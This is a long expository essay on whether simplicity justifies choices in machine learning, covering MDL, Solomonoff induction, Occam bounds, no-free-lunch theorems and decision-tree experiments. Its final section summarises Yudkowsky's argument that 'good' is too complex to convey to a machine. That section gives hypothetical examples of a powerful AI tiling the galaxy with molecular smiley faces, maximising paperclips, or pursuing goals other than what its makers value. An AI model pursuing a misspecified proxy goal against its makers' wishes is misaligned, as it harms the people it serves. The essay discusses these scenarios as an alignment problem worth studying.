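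Many Bayesians would accept this and deny that it is an objection. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) describes an "establishment view" that goes back to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage. On this view, rationality requires coherent degrees of belief and proper updating but does not dictate the prior, so any conclusion is justified only relative to starting assumptions. The equal prior over all classifiers is also such an assumption, and a strange one, since it implies that the grower can learn nothing about untested fruit from tested fruit. Kelly agrees that such circularity needn't be irrational. He objects to presenting it as an explanation of why simplicity leads to the truth, and Bayesians who give this reply concede that it isn't one.

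A Bayesian might add that if "soft" has a positive prior, only finitely many classifiers can have a prior at least as high, because the probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Beyond some length, then, every classifier must have a lower prior than "soft". This doesn't determine the order of the shorter descriptions, so the grower could still rank the switching rule above "soft".

Grünwald defends MDL as a strategy that can work even if the truth is complex, which is also how Sterkenburg defends structural risk minimisation. His example is a learner who fits polynomials to noisy measurements of the curve y = eˣ, which no polynomial matches exactly. When there are few measurements, MDL selects a low degree, whereas a high-degree polynomial fitted to them could be wildly wrong between the points. As measurements accumulate, MDL raises the degree, and the chosen polynomials approach the curve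 over any finite interval.

Kelly accepts that simple models often predict better from small samples, but says that predicting well is a different goal from finding the true theory. Even someone who knew the true theory might predict better with an oversimplified one, because the true theory could have too many parameters to estimate from the available data. Kelly therefore grants what matters to a grower who only wants to label more fruit from the same supply, but not that the simple rule will still work if the supply changes. He instead defends Ockham's razor by arguing that preferring simple theories minimises the number of times an inquirer has to change their mind before reaching the truth.

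### Solomonoff's mixture over all programs

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a single prior for every prediction problem. The learner sees a sequence of bits and must predict the next one. Solomonoff's method considers every program, in some fixed programming language, whose output begins with the bits seen so far, and gives each program of L bits the weight 2^(−L). The probability that the next bit is 1 is the total weight of the programs that print 1 next, divided by the total weight of those that print either 0 or 1 next. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) argues that the method resolves problems that have troubled other accounts of induction, such as the paradox of the black ravens.

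If a k-bit program prints the true sequence, the probabilities that the method gives to wrong bits add up to at most k ln 2, however long the sequence. That program always survives, so the total surviving weight never falls below 2^(−k). Each time the method gives the correct next bit a probability of p, the surviving weight shrinks to at most p times what it was, so the product of these probabilities can't fall below 2^(−k) either. The bound follows because 1 − p is never more than ln(1/p). *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) states this classic bound with an added constant. For a 100-bit program, the bound is about 69 plus the constant, even over an infinite sequence.

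Sterkenburg describes two more general guarantees. If a computable random process generates the sequence, the predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. On any sequence, the method's total loss exceeds that of any given computable predictor by at most a constant, where the loss on each bit is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to it.

Classification needs a further result because the learner only has to predict the labels, not the objects. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of telling black-and-white films from colour ones. The rule is simple, but any realistic process that generates films is extremely complex, so a bound based on the complexity of the whole sequence is very weak. They proved that the sum of the squared errors on the labels is at most a polynomial in the length of the classifier's program, however complex the films are, provided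 the program runs within a fixed time limit. The sum of the unsquared errors can grow without limit, though very slowly, even when the correct rule labels everything 0.

No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method in full. Sterkenburg shows this by adapting an argument that Hilary Putnam made in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Given any computable predictor, one can build a computable sequence that it never learns by always choosing a next bit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. A predictor that learns every computable sequence therefore can't be computable. People can approximate Solomonoff's method by limiting the length and running time of the programs, but the approximation loses the guarantee of learning every computable sequence. Sterkenburg adds that any computable predictor counts as an approximation for some choice of programming language, so the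 advice to approximate Solomonoff's method is very weak.

He also doubts that simplicity explains the guarantee. The proof only requires every computable source to start with some positive weight, and many weightings that ignore length would meet that condition. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the method succeeds in the long run even with a terrible choice of language. Length does affect how many errors the method may make first, since a source with less weight has a looser bound, but so would any other ranking. Sterkenburg concludes that a learner still has to ask which assumptions suit the problem, as on the establishment view. So Solomonoff's prior doesn't answer Kelly's charge.

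### What MDL does with noisy labels

When labels are noisy, MDL can keep choosing a bad classifier however much data it has, even when a much better one has a short description. Grünwald and Langford proved this in 2004 in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*.

Their construction contains one good classifier, with an error rate of, say, 20 per cent, and an endless list of bad ones, each with an error rate of 35 per cent. The bad classifiers are all correct on the 30 per cent of cases that are easy and guess independently on the rest. With 10,000 examples, each has about a 1 in 2^7000 chance of fitting perfectly. But the list is endless, so one that fits will probably appear within roughly the first 2^7000 places, and specifying its place takes about 7,000 bits. The good classifier takes few bits to specify, but listing its 2,000 or so mistakes takes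 about 7,200, so MDL selects the bad one. Both description lengths grow in proportion to the data, so collecting more examples doesn't help. The gap between the two error rates can reach 16 percentage points in their theorem. Bayesian prediction by a vote of all the classifiers, weighted by their posterior probabilities, can do just as badly.

The failure depends on a false assumption about the noise. The Bayesian calculation for rules A and B assumed that mistakes are random and equally likely for every fruit. When this assumption holds for the best classifier, MDL eventually finds it. The assumption is false in Grünwald and Langford's example, because the bad classifiers all agree on the easy cases, and their agreement reveals when the good one is wrong. The result also depends on the code, and the gap shrinks if the code uses more bits for places far down the list. The example is artificial,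 but *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) reports that Grünwald and van Ommen later found the same problem in ordinary linear regression.

Grünwald and Langford also proved that a learner who picks the classifier with the lowest Occam bound avoids the problem. In the example, the bound is about 49 per cent for the bad classifier, because describing it takes 0.7 bits per example, and a little over 20 per cent for the good one.

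A classifier that fits the training data perfectly reproduces every mislabelled example. Manoj and Srebro (2023) proved in *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length* that this does limited harm if the learner chooses the shortest program that fits. Suppose a short program gives the correct rule, and a fraction r of all labels is then reversed at random. As the training set grows, the error of the shortest perfect fit approaches 2r(1 − r). With 10 per cent noise, that is 18 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the correct rule, which gets only the noisy labels wrong.

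The formula comes from how a short program can fit noise. A program could store the mislabelled objects one by one, which would hardly affect its predictions for new objects, but identifying each object takes many bits. A shorter program combines the correct rule with a scrambling function that reverses a fraction r of labels in a random-looking pattern, and stores a number that makes the pattern match the noise in the training data. On new objects the function still reverses a fraction r of the labels, but independently of the noise. The prediction is wrong when either the function or the noise reverses the label, but not both, which has probability 2r(1 − r). In this case the shorter program predicts worse than the longer one.

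For any other kind of noise, the scrambling program still fits the data with about H(r) bits per example, where H(r) = −r log₂ r − (1 − r) log₂(1 − r), so the shortest program can't be much longer. The reasoning behind the Occam bound then limits the error to 1 − 2^(−H(r)) as the data grow. This limit is below one half whenever r is below one half.

| Error of the best rule | Shortest perfect fit, random noise | Limit for any kind of noise |
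|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 18% |
| 10% | 18% | 28% |
| 20% | 32% | 39% |
| 30% | 42% | 46% |

This protection comes from the programming language, in which a short program can always patch a good rule. In *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, Zhu and Srebro (2025) allowed any code and found that the shortest perfect fit can then have an error rate close to 100 per cent. Standard MDL, which permits exceptions, does better. Its worst possible error in the limit is exactly 1 − 2^(−H(r)), the same figure that Manoj and Srebro found as a limit for programs.

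Zhu and Srebro's remedy is to penalise length more heavily. If the learner multiplies the length of the rule by a weight that grows roughly with the square root of the number of examples, the error approaches that of the best rule. A weight that grows in proportion to the number of examples may leave the learner with a rule no better than guessing. The Occam bound also penalises length more heavily than standard MDL does. In the example with 100 fruits, a learner using MDL abandons the 10-bit rule at 13 mistakes, but one comparing the Occam bound's error limits at 99 per cent confidence would keep it until 23.

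*Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification* (Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2026) extends these results to learners that draw each prediction from a posterior distribution over classifiers. The worst-case errors are the same, and no fixed prior on the noise rate removes them. The heavier penalty corresponds to a prior that changes with the sample size, and such a prior is hard to interpret as a belief about how noisy the labels are.

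## The view that simplicity itself does no work

The Occam bound holds whether or not short classifiers tend to be correct. Several computer scientists and philosophers have concluded that simplicity itself does not help a learner. They attribute its apparent benefits to things that often come with it, such as a short list of candidates or a good match between the learner and the problem.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

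In the early 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved that all learning algorithms predict unseen cases equally well on average if every possible labelling of those cases counts equally. Schaffer called the result a conservation law, because an algorithm's gains on some problems must equal its losses on others.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) give a small example in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*. Someone eats oatmeal on three mornings and predicts each time whether it will be tasty, knowing only how it tasted before. There are eight possible histories and 2⁷ = 128 methods of prediction. Each method is right on all three mornings in one history, right twice in three histories, right once in three, and always wrong in one. Across the eight histories, expecting the past to continue therefore does no better or worse than expecting it to reverse.

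The same holds for the grower's 256 consistent classifiers. Whichever one the grower picks, whether "soft", the switching rule or a rule with no pattern, exactly one of the 256 agrees with it about all eight new-orchard kinds, eight agree about seven, 28 agree about six, and on average they agree about four. A preference for simplicity therefore can't help on every problem. If it helps in practice, that must have something to do with the problems people actually meet.

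Wolpert drew the stronger conclusion that there is no formal reason to prefer one algorithm to another. On his average, cross-validation does no better than "anti-cross-validation", which picks the candidate that does worst on the held-back data. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he argues that two scientists who choose from the same set of algorithms in different ways are also two learning algorithms, so there is no a priori basis for preferring one's hypothesis to the other's.

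Critics soon objected to weighting all labellings equally. Rao, Gordon and Spears pointed out in 1995 that this average amounts to assuming a random universe, in which each unseen label is a coin flip regardless of what the learner has already seen. This is again the equal prior over all classifiers. Wolpert answered that a different weighting could favour any algorithm, so anyone who trusts a particular one has to show that it suits the world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the burden of proof is Wolpert's, because he needs the equal weighting to make all algorithms equivalent and gives no good reason for it. They also doubt that it makes sense to speak of the objective chance of a learning problem.

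A weaker result holds without any weighting. For every fixed procedure that turns data into a classifier, there is a problem on which it does badly and another procedure does well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this but deny that most standard methods are such fixed procedures. Minimising training error takes two inputs, the data and a class of classifiers that the user chooses to suit the problem. It still has guarantees relative to that class, whereas maximising training error has none, so learning theory can still rank methods.

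The Occam bound also holds when labels are random, but a short rule would then almost never fit a large data set. If coin flips decide the labels of 1,000 different objects, the chance that any rule of 50 bits or less fits them all is at most 2⁵⁰/2¹⁰⁰⁰. The bound applies when a short rule fits the data, but it doesn't guarantee that one will.

### A short list of long rules

A different objection concerns the proof of the bound. Judea Pearl studied the link between a model's complexity and its credibility in 1978, nine years before Blumer and his co-authors introduced Occam algorithms. He found that learning requires a suitably restricted set of hypotheses and that simplicity was incidental. Keinath-Esmail and Louis quote him as saying that "no logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility".

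Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, illustrates this view with a deliberately convoluted set of rules. Suppose we number every possible rule, shortest first, and keep only those whose number is m^(m^m), where m is a prime no larger than the number of training examples. With 1,000 examples, this leaves 168 rules, one for each prime up to 1,000. The rule for m = 2 is number 16, near the start of the list. The rule for m = 5 takes about 7,300 bits to write down. For m = 997, the largest of these primes, the rule's length in bits is a number with nearly 3,000 digits.

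A rule with a true error of 2 per cent fits 1,000 random examples with probability 0.98^1000, or about 1.7 in a billion. By the union bound, the chance that any of the 168 rules with a true error of 2 per cent or more fits them all is at most 168 times that, or about 2.8 in ten million. If one of these complex rules fits, the grower can trust it about as much as a rule with a seven-bit description.

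A defender of simplicity could reply that the rules only look complex. The formula and the number 997 are enough to specify the last one, so its Kolmogorov complexity is low. But Shalizi adds that a random set of rules would work just as well, provided it is equally sparse. Suppose the grower draws 168 rules at random from all those that take a million bits to describe. Hardly any of them will have a much shorter description in a code fixed before the draw, yet the calculation is the same.

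The grower could write a new code that gives each of the 168 rules an eight-bit codeword, and the Occam bound would then apply to them directly. So for the bound, a short description means only that a rule was on a short list before the data came in. Calling the rules on the list "simple" requires a further reason to prefer one code to another.

Small classes and simple rules do tend to go together. Sterkenburg suggests that this is because most measures of complexity classify far more objects as complex than as simple, so a class that contains every rule at a given level of complexity usually has a higher capacity when that level is higher. Limiting complexity is therefore a convenient way to limit capacity, but a learner could limit capacity in other ways.

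Shalizi also objects, as Kelly does, that the bounds are about prediction, whereas Occam's razor is about truth. He says a real defence of the razor would have to explain why choosing the simplest theory leads to the truth better than choosing the theory whose statement contains the fewest letter e's.

### The "Anti-Occam" theorem

Herrmann (2020), in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, supported the objection with a theorem. An Occam algorithm in effect considers only the C simplest rules, where C is a limited number, and the proof that it learns depends only on how many rules it considers. Herrmann therefore defined an algorithm that considers only the C most complex rules, and proved that it needs no more examples than the Occam algorithm. If the original theorem supports Occam's razor, then by the same reasoning Herrmann's theorem supports the opposite principle.

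Both theorems need the restricted set to contain a rule that fits. Herrmann argued that because the learner doesn't know the correct rule, it can't be sure that rule is among the C simplest. He concluded that Occam algorithms rely on an unstated "similarity" assumption that any set of C rules will contain one close enough to the truth to fit the sample. If that assumption holds, the most complex rules will do as well as the simplest.

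Keinath-Esmail and Louis reject the similarity assumption. The length limit on an Occam algorithm's output is never lower than the length of the correct rule, so the correct rule is always among the candidates, whereas a set of complex rules may not include it. They also argue that there may be no "most complex" rules, because people can lengthen any description indefinitely without changing what it describes. One could count only the shortest description of each rule, but finding these is intractable for some classes.

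Even if we grant Herrmann a finite list, a learner who starts at the complex end must include every rule above some length to be sure of including the correct one, and that is nearly all the rules. With 20 yes/no features, there are about a million kinds of object, and the number of possible rules is 2 to the power of about a million. For a true error of at most 10 per cent with 99 per cent confidence, the union bound then requires nearly 7 million examples, several times the number of kinds of object. If the correct rule takes at most 100 bits, a learner who considers only rules up to that length needs about 700 examples.

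Keinath-Esmail and Louis agree with Herrmann's main conclusion that any sufficiently small set of rules will do if it contains the correct rule or one close to it. They imagine a learner who knows that the correct rule's number is a Ramanujan prime multiplied by a digit taken from the Riemann zeta function. That learner could ignore simplicity and still succeed. They don't think Board and Pitt's converse changes this. They describe the remarks about Occam's razor in the 1987 paper as "decorative prose", and note that one of its authors later wrote of Occam algorithms as searching a "small" class, without mentioning simplicity.

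Their remaining defence of simplicity is a practical one, that it gives a convenient order in which to search. There are few short descriptions, so starting with the shortest keeps the early stages of the search small. They say that, in principle, any other whole-number property with a lowest value could replace length.

Shalizi sympathises with much of this reply but thinks it is unfair to Herrmann. In his view, the Anti-Occam algorithms are well defined once someone has fixed a way of writing rules down, and Occam algorithms depend on that choice just as much. The remaining difference is modest. Nearly all long rules must come late in any infinite list, just as most must have low priors, but a list can still begin with whichever long rules its designer likes, as Shalizi's list of primes does.

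### Experiments with larger classifiers

Pedro Domingos argued in 1999 that people confuse two principles under the name Occam's razor. He accepts the first, which is to prefer the simpler of two classifiers that will do equally well on new cases, because people find it easier to understand. The second is to prefer the simpler of two classifiers that fit the training data equally well, because it will probably do better on new cases. He calls this one false as a universal principle and a failure as a rule of thumb, and would rather use knowledge of the subject to limit the candidates.

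Most of the relevant experiments use decision trees. A decision tree is a branching series of questions about an object's features, with a label at the end of each branch, and its size is the number of questions in it. In *Exploring the Decision Forest*, Murphy and Pazzani (1994) built every tree that fitted a set of training data, except those with pointless questions. In their main experiment, each object had five yes/no features. The correct label was "yes" if the object had either features X, Y and Z or features A and B, and the smallest tree that expresses this rule has eight questions. In each of 100 trials, they trained on 20 of the 32 possible objects and tested on the other 12.

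On average, there were 28 consistent trees with six questions, 377 with eight and 5,069 with thirteen. Trees with five questions predicted better on average than trees with four, and trees with seven did better than trees with six. The error rose steadily from seven questions to sixteen. When Murphy and Pazzani trained on 31 of the 32 objects, every consistent tree with fewer than eight questions got the last object wrong, because no tree that small labels all 32 correctly.

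The same experiments also give small trees a good deal of support. In 1,000 further trials, the smallest consistent trees were more likely to beat a larger tree than to lose to it, except in rare cases when the sizes differed extremely. For two easier targets, which depended on only one or two features, the smallest trees were the most accurate. In data about space shuttle landings, error rose with tree size throughout. But the advantage could reverse on particular samples. When the smallest consistent tree for the original target had six questions, a randomly chosen tree with eight was more accurate 56 per cent of the time and equally accurate 21 per cent.

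Murphy and Pazzani suggest that Occam's razor may be a claim about which concepts a learner is likely to encounter. Murphy later found that a bias towards small trees did well when the target concept was simple and a bias towards large trees did well when it was complex, which fits this suggestion. Murphy and Pazzani still advise a learner with no relevant knowledge to prefer simpler hypotheses. There are so many complex trees that a learner who favours complexity in general is unlikely to pick a good one. To learn a complex concept reliably, the learner needs some reason to favour particular complex hypotheses.

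Webb (1996), in *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor*, supplied such a reason. He began with trees built by C4.5, a widely used program that stops adding questions once a tree fits the training data adequately. This leaves some regions with no training examples, and they take the label of the branch they fall in. In Webb's illustration, C4.5 labels everything with a low value of A "positive" because of three positive examples, all of which also have low values of B. The five examples with high values of B are all negative, and no training example has both a low A and a high B. Webb's procedure relabels that region "negative", on the assumption that similar objects tend to belong to the same class, because five negative examples out of five are slightly stronger evidence than three positive examples out of three.

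Each change of this kind adds a question to the tree without changing how it labels any training example. If size were a guide to accuracy, the larger trees should usually have done worse. Webb tested them on thirteen data sets, most of them medical, with 100 random splits of each into training and test data. He ran the comparison both with and without pruning, which removes poorly supported branches. His procedure made most trees about 50 per cent larger. The larger trees were significantly more accurate in fifteen of the 26 comparisons and significantly less accurate in two.

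The improvements were small, as a few of the results without pruning show:

| Data set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tree size before | Tree size after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease (Cleveland) | 72.8% | 74.4% | 67 | 100 |
| Diabetes | 70.2% | 71.3% | 165 | 239 |
| Breast cancer | 94.1% | 94.4% | 38 | 64 |
| Underactive thyroid | 99.51% | 99.46% | 29 | 48 |

Webb's sizes include both the questions and the labels at the ends of branches. The heart disease result was the largest gain of the 26, and both losses came from the thyroid data.

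These results count against the principle that, of two trees with identical training fit, the smaller will usually predict better. But as Webb says explicitly, they don't support complexity for its own sake. He added questions only where he had evidence for them, and he tested only one measure of simplicity, the size of the written tree. Pruning still helped in eight of the thirteen data sets, where his procedure gave better results when it started from pruned trees. In a separate study, *A heuristic covering algorithm has higher predictive accuracy than learning all rules*, Webb (1996) found that redundant rules stop being useful if a learner keeps every one.

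Ensembles, which combine the votes of many classifiers, raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Bagging trains each classifier on a different random sample of the data. Boosting trains them in sequence, each time giving more weight to the examples that the previous classifier got wrong. Either method may produce hundreds of trees, which together often predict better than any one of them. In *Decision tree grafting*, a page about his later work, Webb compares the effect of his added branches to that of bagging, and gives as an advantage that the user gets a single readable tree.

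*Kevin T. Kelly's Ockham Efficiency Theorem*, an online essay, presents boosting as a challenge to anyone who defends the razor as a protection against overfitting. Several readers disagreed in the comments. One pointed out that boosting can overfit too, and argued that counting classifiers is a poor way to measure an ensemble's complexity. Adding a fifth classifier with a very small weight to an ensemble of four hardly changes the predictions, so it would be odd to call the result 25 per cent more complex. An ensemble may take many bits to write down and still be unable to fit arbitrary labels. On this account, low capacity is still linked to good prediction, but description length is no longer the measure of complexity, which is largely what Pearl and Shalizi were asking for.

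### Fewer changes of mind

Kelly agrees with the sceptics about the bounds. He says the PAC theorem would support always choosing a rule close to some very verbose one, if the set of such rules were small enough. But he thinks Occam's razor has a different justification, which doesn't assume that the truth is simple or that simple theories deserve a higher prior.

His main example is a device that emits particles at irregular intervals. It will emit only finitely many, and an inquirer has to work out the total without knowing when it will stop. An inquirer who follows Ockham's razor answers with the number of particles seen so far, and so changes their mind at most once for each particle.

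Now suppose that two particles have appeared and a bolder inquirer answers "three". If no more appear, this inquirer must eventually go back to "two" to reach the truth. A third particle may then appear and force them to return to "three", so they change their mind twice where the cautious inquirer changes it once. The same can happen whenever an inquirer's answer goes beyond the evidence, and no strategy that is sure to reach the truth eventually can guarantee fewer changes than the cautious one.

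Kelly answers his own comparison of the razor to a broken thermometer with another analogy. A resident of a small town can give every lost driver the same directions to the motorway without knowing where any of them is going. The directions are good because drivers who ignore them risk having to turn round. Similarly, he argues, the razor can help an inquirer reach the truth without containing any information about what the truth is.

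Kelly also uses the argument to define simplicity without measuring the length of anything. A third particle can go undetected for any amount of time, so seeing only two never rules out the theory that there are three. Detecting a third would refute the theory that there are only two, which makes the two-particle theory the simpler one. Kelly applies the same idea to the degree of a polynomial and the number of links in a causal diagram, where a small extra effect may take an arbitrarily large amount of data to detect.

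Some philosophers object that changes of mind are a practical nuisance with no bearing on knowledge. Kelly replies that scientists rightly disapprove of retracted papers. He adds that philosophers already care about whether a claim is verifiable. A claim is verifiable if an inquirer can start by answering "no" and be sure of reaching the truth with at most one change of mind.

One reader of the online essay complained that the rules of the game, in which Nature is an opponent who reveals evidence at the worst possible moment, seem designed to favor the razor. The essay's author answered that a worst-case argument lets Kelly avoid assuming a prior. Another reader asked about a device that has emitted a particle every ten seconds for a million seconds. Kelly's razor makes no prediction about the next ten seconds, and according to this reader, Kelly considers that the correct result.

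Shalizi, a friend of Kelly's, is much more favourable. In his note *Occam's Razor*, updated in 2026, he writes that experience seems to contradict the hope that simpler theories are more likely to be true. He calls Kelly's work nearly the only defence of the razor he knows that doesn't beg the question, change the subject or make massive assumptions about the world. He finds the theorems' definitions of "complexity" and "faster" less than compelling, but he expects that someone can repair them.

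The argument's main limitation for choosing among classifiers is that it seldom applies. Kelly says that it supports the razor for families of models with adjustable parameters, but not for inferring arbitrary computable functions, where people use program length to measure simplicity. It doesn't favour "soft" over the switching rule either, because the two rules can't both fit the data once the grower tests a single fruit from the new orchard. Kelly's version of the razor is never to choose a theory unless it is the uniquely simplest one that fits, so he would advise the grower to wait for that fruit before deciding.

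## The argument that "good" is too complex to state in words

A learner that prefers short rules does well when the correct rule is short. In *Magical Categories* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that the rule for "good" is far too complicated to convey to a machine through either a definition or a set of labelled examples. He was attacking a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who wanted to build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. What these machines learned would become the built-in values of more intelligent machines.

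### Counting the possible concepts

Yudkowsky starts with the number of possible classifiers, which he calls concepts. A 256-by-256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images, a number with 19,729 digits. Each concept either includes or excludes each image, so there are 2^(2^65,536) concepts. As with the fruit, a learner with no inductive bias could not settle on one concept until it had seen a label for every possible image.

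His earlier essay *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* works through a smaller case, adapted from a textbook by Tom Mitchell, in which the task is to learn which days are good for tennis. The sky can be sunny, cloudy or rainy, and temperature, humidity and wind have two values each, which makes 24 kinds of day. A concept labels each kind good or bad, so there are 2^24 = 16,777,216 concepts. A learner could consider only rules that, for each attribute, either require one value or ignore it. There are 109 of these, counting the rule that rejects every day.

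Adding the temperature of the water doubles the kinds of day to 48 and raises the number of such rules to 325. If each labelled day eliminates about half the remaining rules, nine days are enough to find the right one, while a learner that considers every concept needs to see all 48 kinds. Picking one concept out of 2^48 takes 48 bits, and the restriction supplies about 40 of them before the learner has seen any days. With forty yes/no attributes, the restricted learner needs about 64 examples and the unrestricted one more than a trillion. Yudkowsky concludes that learning is "nearly all inductive bias". The restricted learner cannot learn "sunny or warm", however, because no rule on its short list expresses that concept.

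In that essay, Yudkowsky shares the usual preference for simple boundaries when the aim is to predict what will happen. Socrates is not shaped exactly like anyone who drank hemlock before him, so a person who expects the hemlock to kill him must be relying on a simple boundary around human beings in general. A list of the exact shapes of past victims would fit the evidence but would be no use for predicting whether Socrates will die. Yudkowsky thinks "good" is different because its boundary also depends on what people want.

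### Two ways to extend "smile"

In his main example, a machine learns "smile" from three smiles as positive examples and four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car as negative ones. The machine later becomes far more intelligent than people and meets new items: one smile, two frowns, two cats, two galaxies, two factories that build things molecule by molecule, and two molecular smiley faces. One way of extending the concept counts only the new smile as positive, while another also counts both molecular faces.

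Both concepts fit the training data, and if the learner considers every possible concept, so do all 2^11 = 2,048 ways of labelling the new items. How the machine generalises determines which concept it adopts, but the correct one depends on what its makers want. Yudkowsky expects a machine that adopts the second concept and values smiles to cover the galaxy with tiny smiley faces.

The grower faced the same problem in choosing between "soft" and the switching rule, but nearly everyone wanted the simpler rule there. Here the simpler rule may be "has the shape of a smile", and people want one with more conditions. Those conditions vary with the purpose. Yudkowsky points out that someone sorting artworks might say that the Mona Lisa is obviously smiling, although she is only paint. People reject the molecular face because they don't want a galaxy full of such faces.

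He calls a category "unnatural" if its boundary depends sensitively on people's values. In a companion essay he compares two poisons, one that destroys a kidney and one that destroys most of the brain but leaves the body breathing. People call only the second fatal, because they care much more about their brains than about one kidney.

Even "paperclip" would be hard to convey to a machine whose goal was to make paperclips. In everyday life we can check whether an object holds papers together, and the exact boundary hardly matters. But a machine that makes as many paperclips as possible might make molecule-sized ones, which nobody had thought to exclude. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from turning a category into a goal, and would remain even if the category were fairly simple.

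Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would not make a mistake that is trivial for people to avoid. Yudkowsky attributes this reply to two errors. People underestimate the complexity of concepts they developed to serve their values, because they settle borderline cases without noticing their reasoning. They also assume that a classification they would find stupid must look stupid to any intelligent machine. If he is right, these errors explain Hibbard's overconfidence, but they don't show which classification a machine would choose.

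Yudkowsky adds that understanding "smile" perfectly would not be enough. A machine that agreed with Hibbard about every facial expression could still, once it was powerful, fix human faces into permanent smiles. The mistake would then be using smiles as a substitute for what is good.

### Considerations that leave no trace

Yudkowsky explains why examples fall short by looking at where their labels come from. A person labels each example using their own judgement, and Yudkowsky describes the labels as a shadow that this judgement casts on the data. If a consideration never affects a label, no learner can recover it from them.

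His example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman whose body kept breathing after severe brain damage, and whose family and the courts disagreed about whether to withdraw life support. Suppose someone trains a machine on pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece. Nobody then was on life support, so everyone in the pictures who is breathing also has a working mind. "Alive means breathing" and "alive means having a mind" therefore fit the labels equally well, but classify Schiavo differently.

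The people who label the pictures may have a settled view about patients on life support that the existing pictures don't show. If so, adding a few pictures of such patients would help. But the labelers may have no view yet. Yudkowsky thinks this is usually the case, because people haven't imagined most of the borderline cases that the future could bring, and would need full moral arguments to settle them. More labels can't help until people have had those arguments. However, his reasoning applies only to what a machine can learn from the labels. A machine that had also read what the Greeks wrote about death and the soul would have more evidence.

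### The burning building

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky argues that the rule is long. He imagines a mindless device, the Outcome Pump, that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. A user in a wheelchair, whose mother is inside a burning building, sets it to favour outcomes in which the mother is far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the user had ruled out explosions, the mother might have fallen from a window and broken her neck.

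Each failure reveals something that the user valued but left out of the wish. The user wants her alive, but also unhurt, free of trauma and in touch with the people she knows. The user would accept, with regret, the death of a family dog that ran for help, but not the death of another person. If the user keeps adding exceptions, the wish grows into a table that judges every possible outcome. Yudkowsky concludes that no safe wish is shorter than an entire human morality. He thinks a finite message could specify every judgement a person would make, but writes that "just because this complexity is finite does not make it small".

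In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to his 2007 essay, complaining that people were citing it as a prediction that superintelligent machines would struggle to understand human values. He says the essay is only about how complex those values are, which affects how much someone has to get right to make a machine want what people want. A machine could know exactly what its makers value and still pursue something else. The note is about the 2007 essay, but *Magical Categories* does describe the main problem as communicating where a category's boundaries lie.

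### Three separate claims

People who discuss this argument often treat three claims as one: that "good" has no short verbal definition, that no feasible set of labelled examples is enough to identify it, and that the simplest classifier consistent with the examples is a different category. Any of these can be true without all the others. The switching rule takes eleven words to define ("soft if from the old orchard, hard if from the new"), but if it is correct, no number of old-orchard examples will be enough to identify it, and the simplest consistent classifier is "soft". Conversely, hardly anyone could write a definition of "cat" that covers every photograph of a cat, yet children learn the word from examples.

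The claim about definitions requires that people value many things that don't reduce to one or two. Yudkowsky says human values don't reduce to happiness or reproductive fitness. A utilitarian who believes only happiness is good would disagree, but would still have to define happiness. Yudkowsky asks whether permanent electrical stimulation of the brain's pleasure centre would count. His evidence is a series of short descriptions that fail, which makes the claim plausible but can't show that every short description fails.

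The claim also assumes that the listener does not already share the speaker's values. Yudkowsky says that "I wish for you to do what I should wish for" is a perfectly safe wish if the genie judges everything as the speaker does. The conditional complexity of "good", given a complete description of human judgement, might therefore be very low.

The number of possible concepts is not enough to support the claim about examples, because it applies equally to "cat" and "soft" and so can't show that "good" is especially hard to learn. The length of the rule for "good" is not enough either. Even if the rule took a million bits, the Occam bound implies that about 7 million random examples would be enough to learn the rule fairly accurately, though finding it might be intractable. Yudkowsky also needs the premise that the machine will face cases from a different source than its examples, where considerations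 that never affected the labels matter. He states this premise openly, and most of *Magical Categories* is an argument for it.

The claim about the simplest classifier requires a measure of complexity and a rule simpler than "good" that fits the same examples. If we measure complexity by program length, such a rule exists whenever "good" takes many more bits to write than there are examples. This is because a program of about m bits can match almost any set of m labels, using the scrambling method that Manoj and Srebro used to fit noise. If "good" takes a million bits and the learner has 100,000 labels, a program about a tenth as long as "good" fits them all.

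This shows that the simplest consistent classifier would pick out a different category, but not that the difference would matter. The two categories might agree about nearly everything the machine encounters. Yudkowsky's conclusion requires them to disagree about things that a powerful machine could produce in large numbers. He offers molecular smiley faces as an example, but says only that the machine's inductive bias may not match what the user has in mind. He doesn't estimate the length of either rule or argue that the machine would choose the shorter one.

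### Wittgenstein on "game"

Philosophers had argued much earlier that people can use a word correctly without being able to define it. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein looks at board games, card games, ball games and the Olympic Games and finds no feature that they all share. Many games have winners and losers, but patience has no competing players, and a child throwing a ball against a wall neither wins nor loses. Chess and tennis both take skill, but different kinds. Wittgenstein finds only overlapping similarities, like those between members of a family. He compares the concept to a thread, which is strong because many fibres overlap, even though no single fibre runs its whole length.

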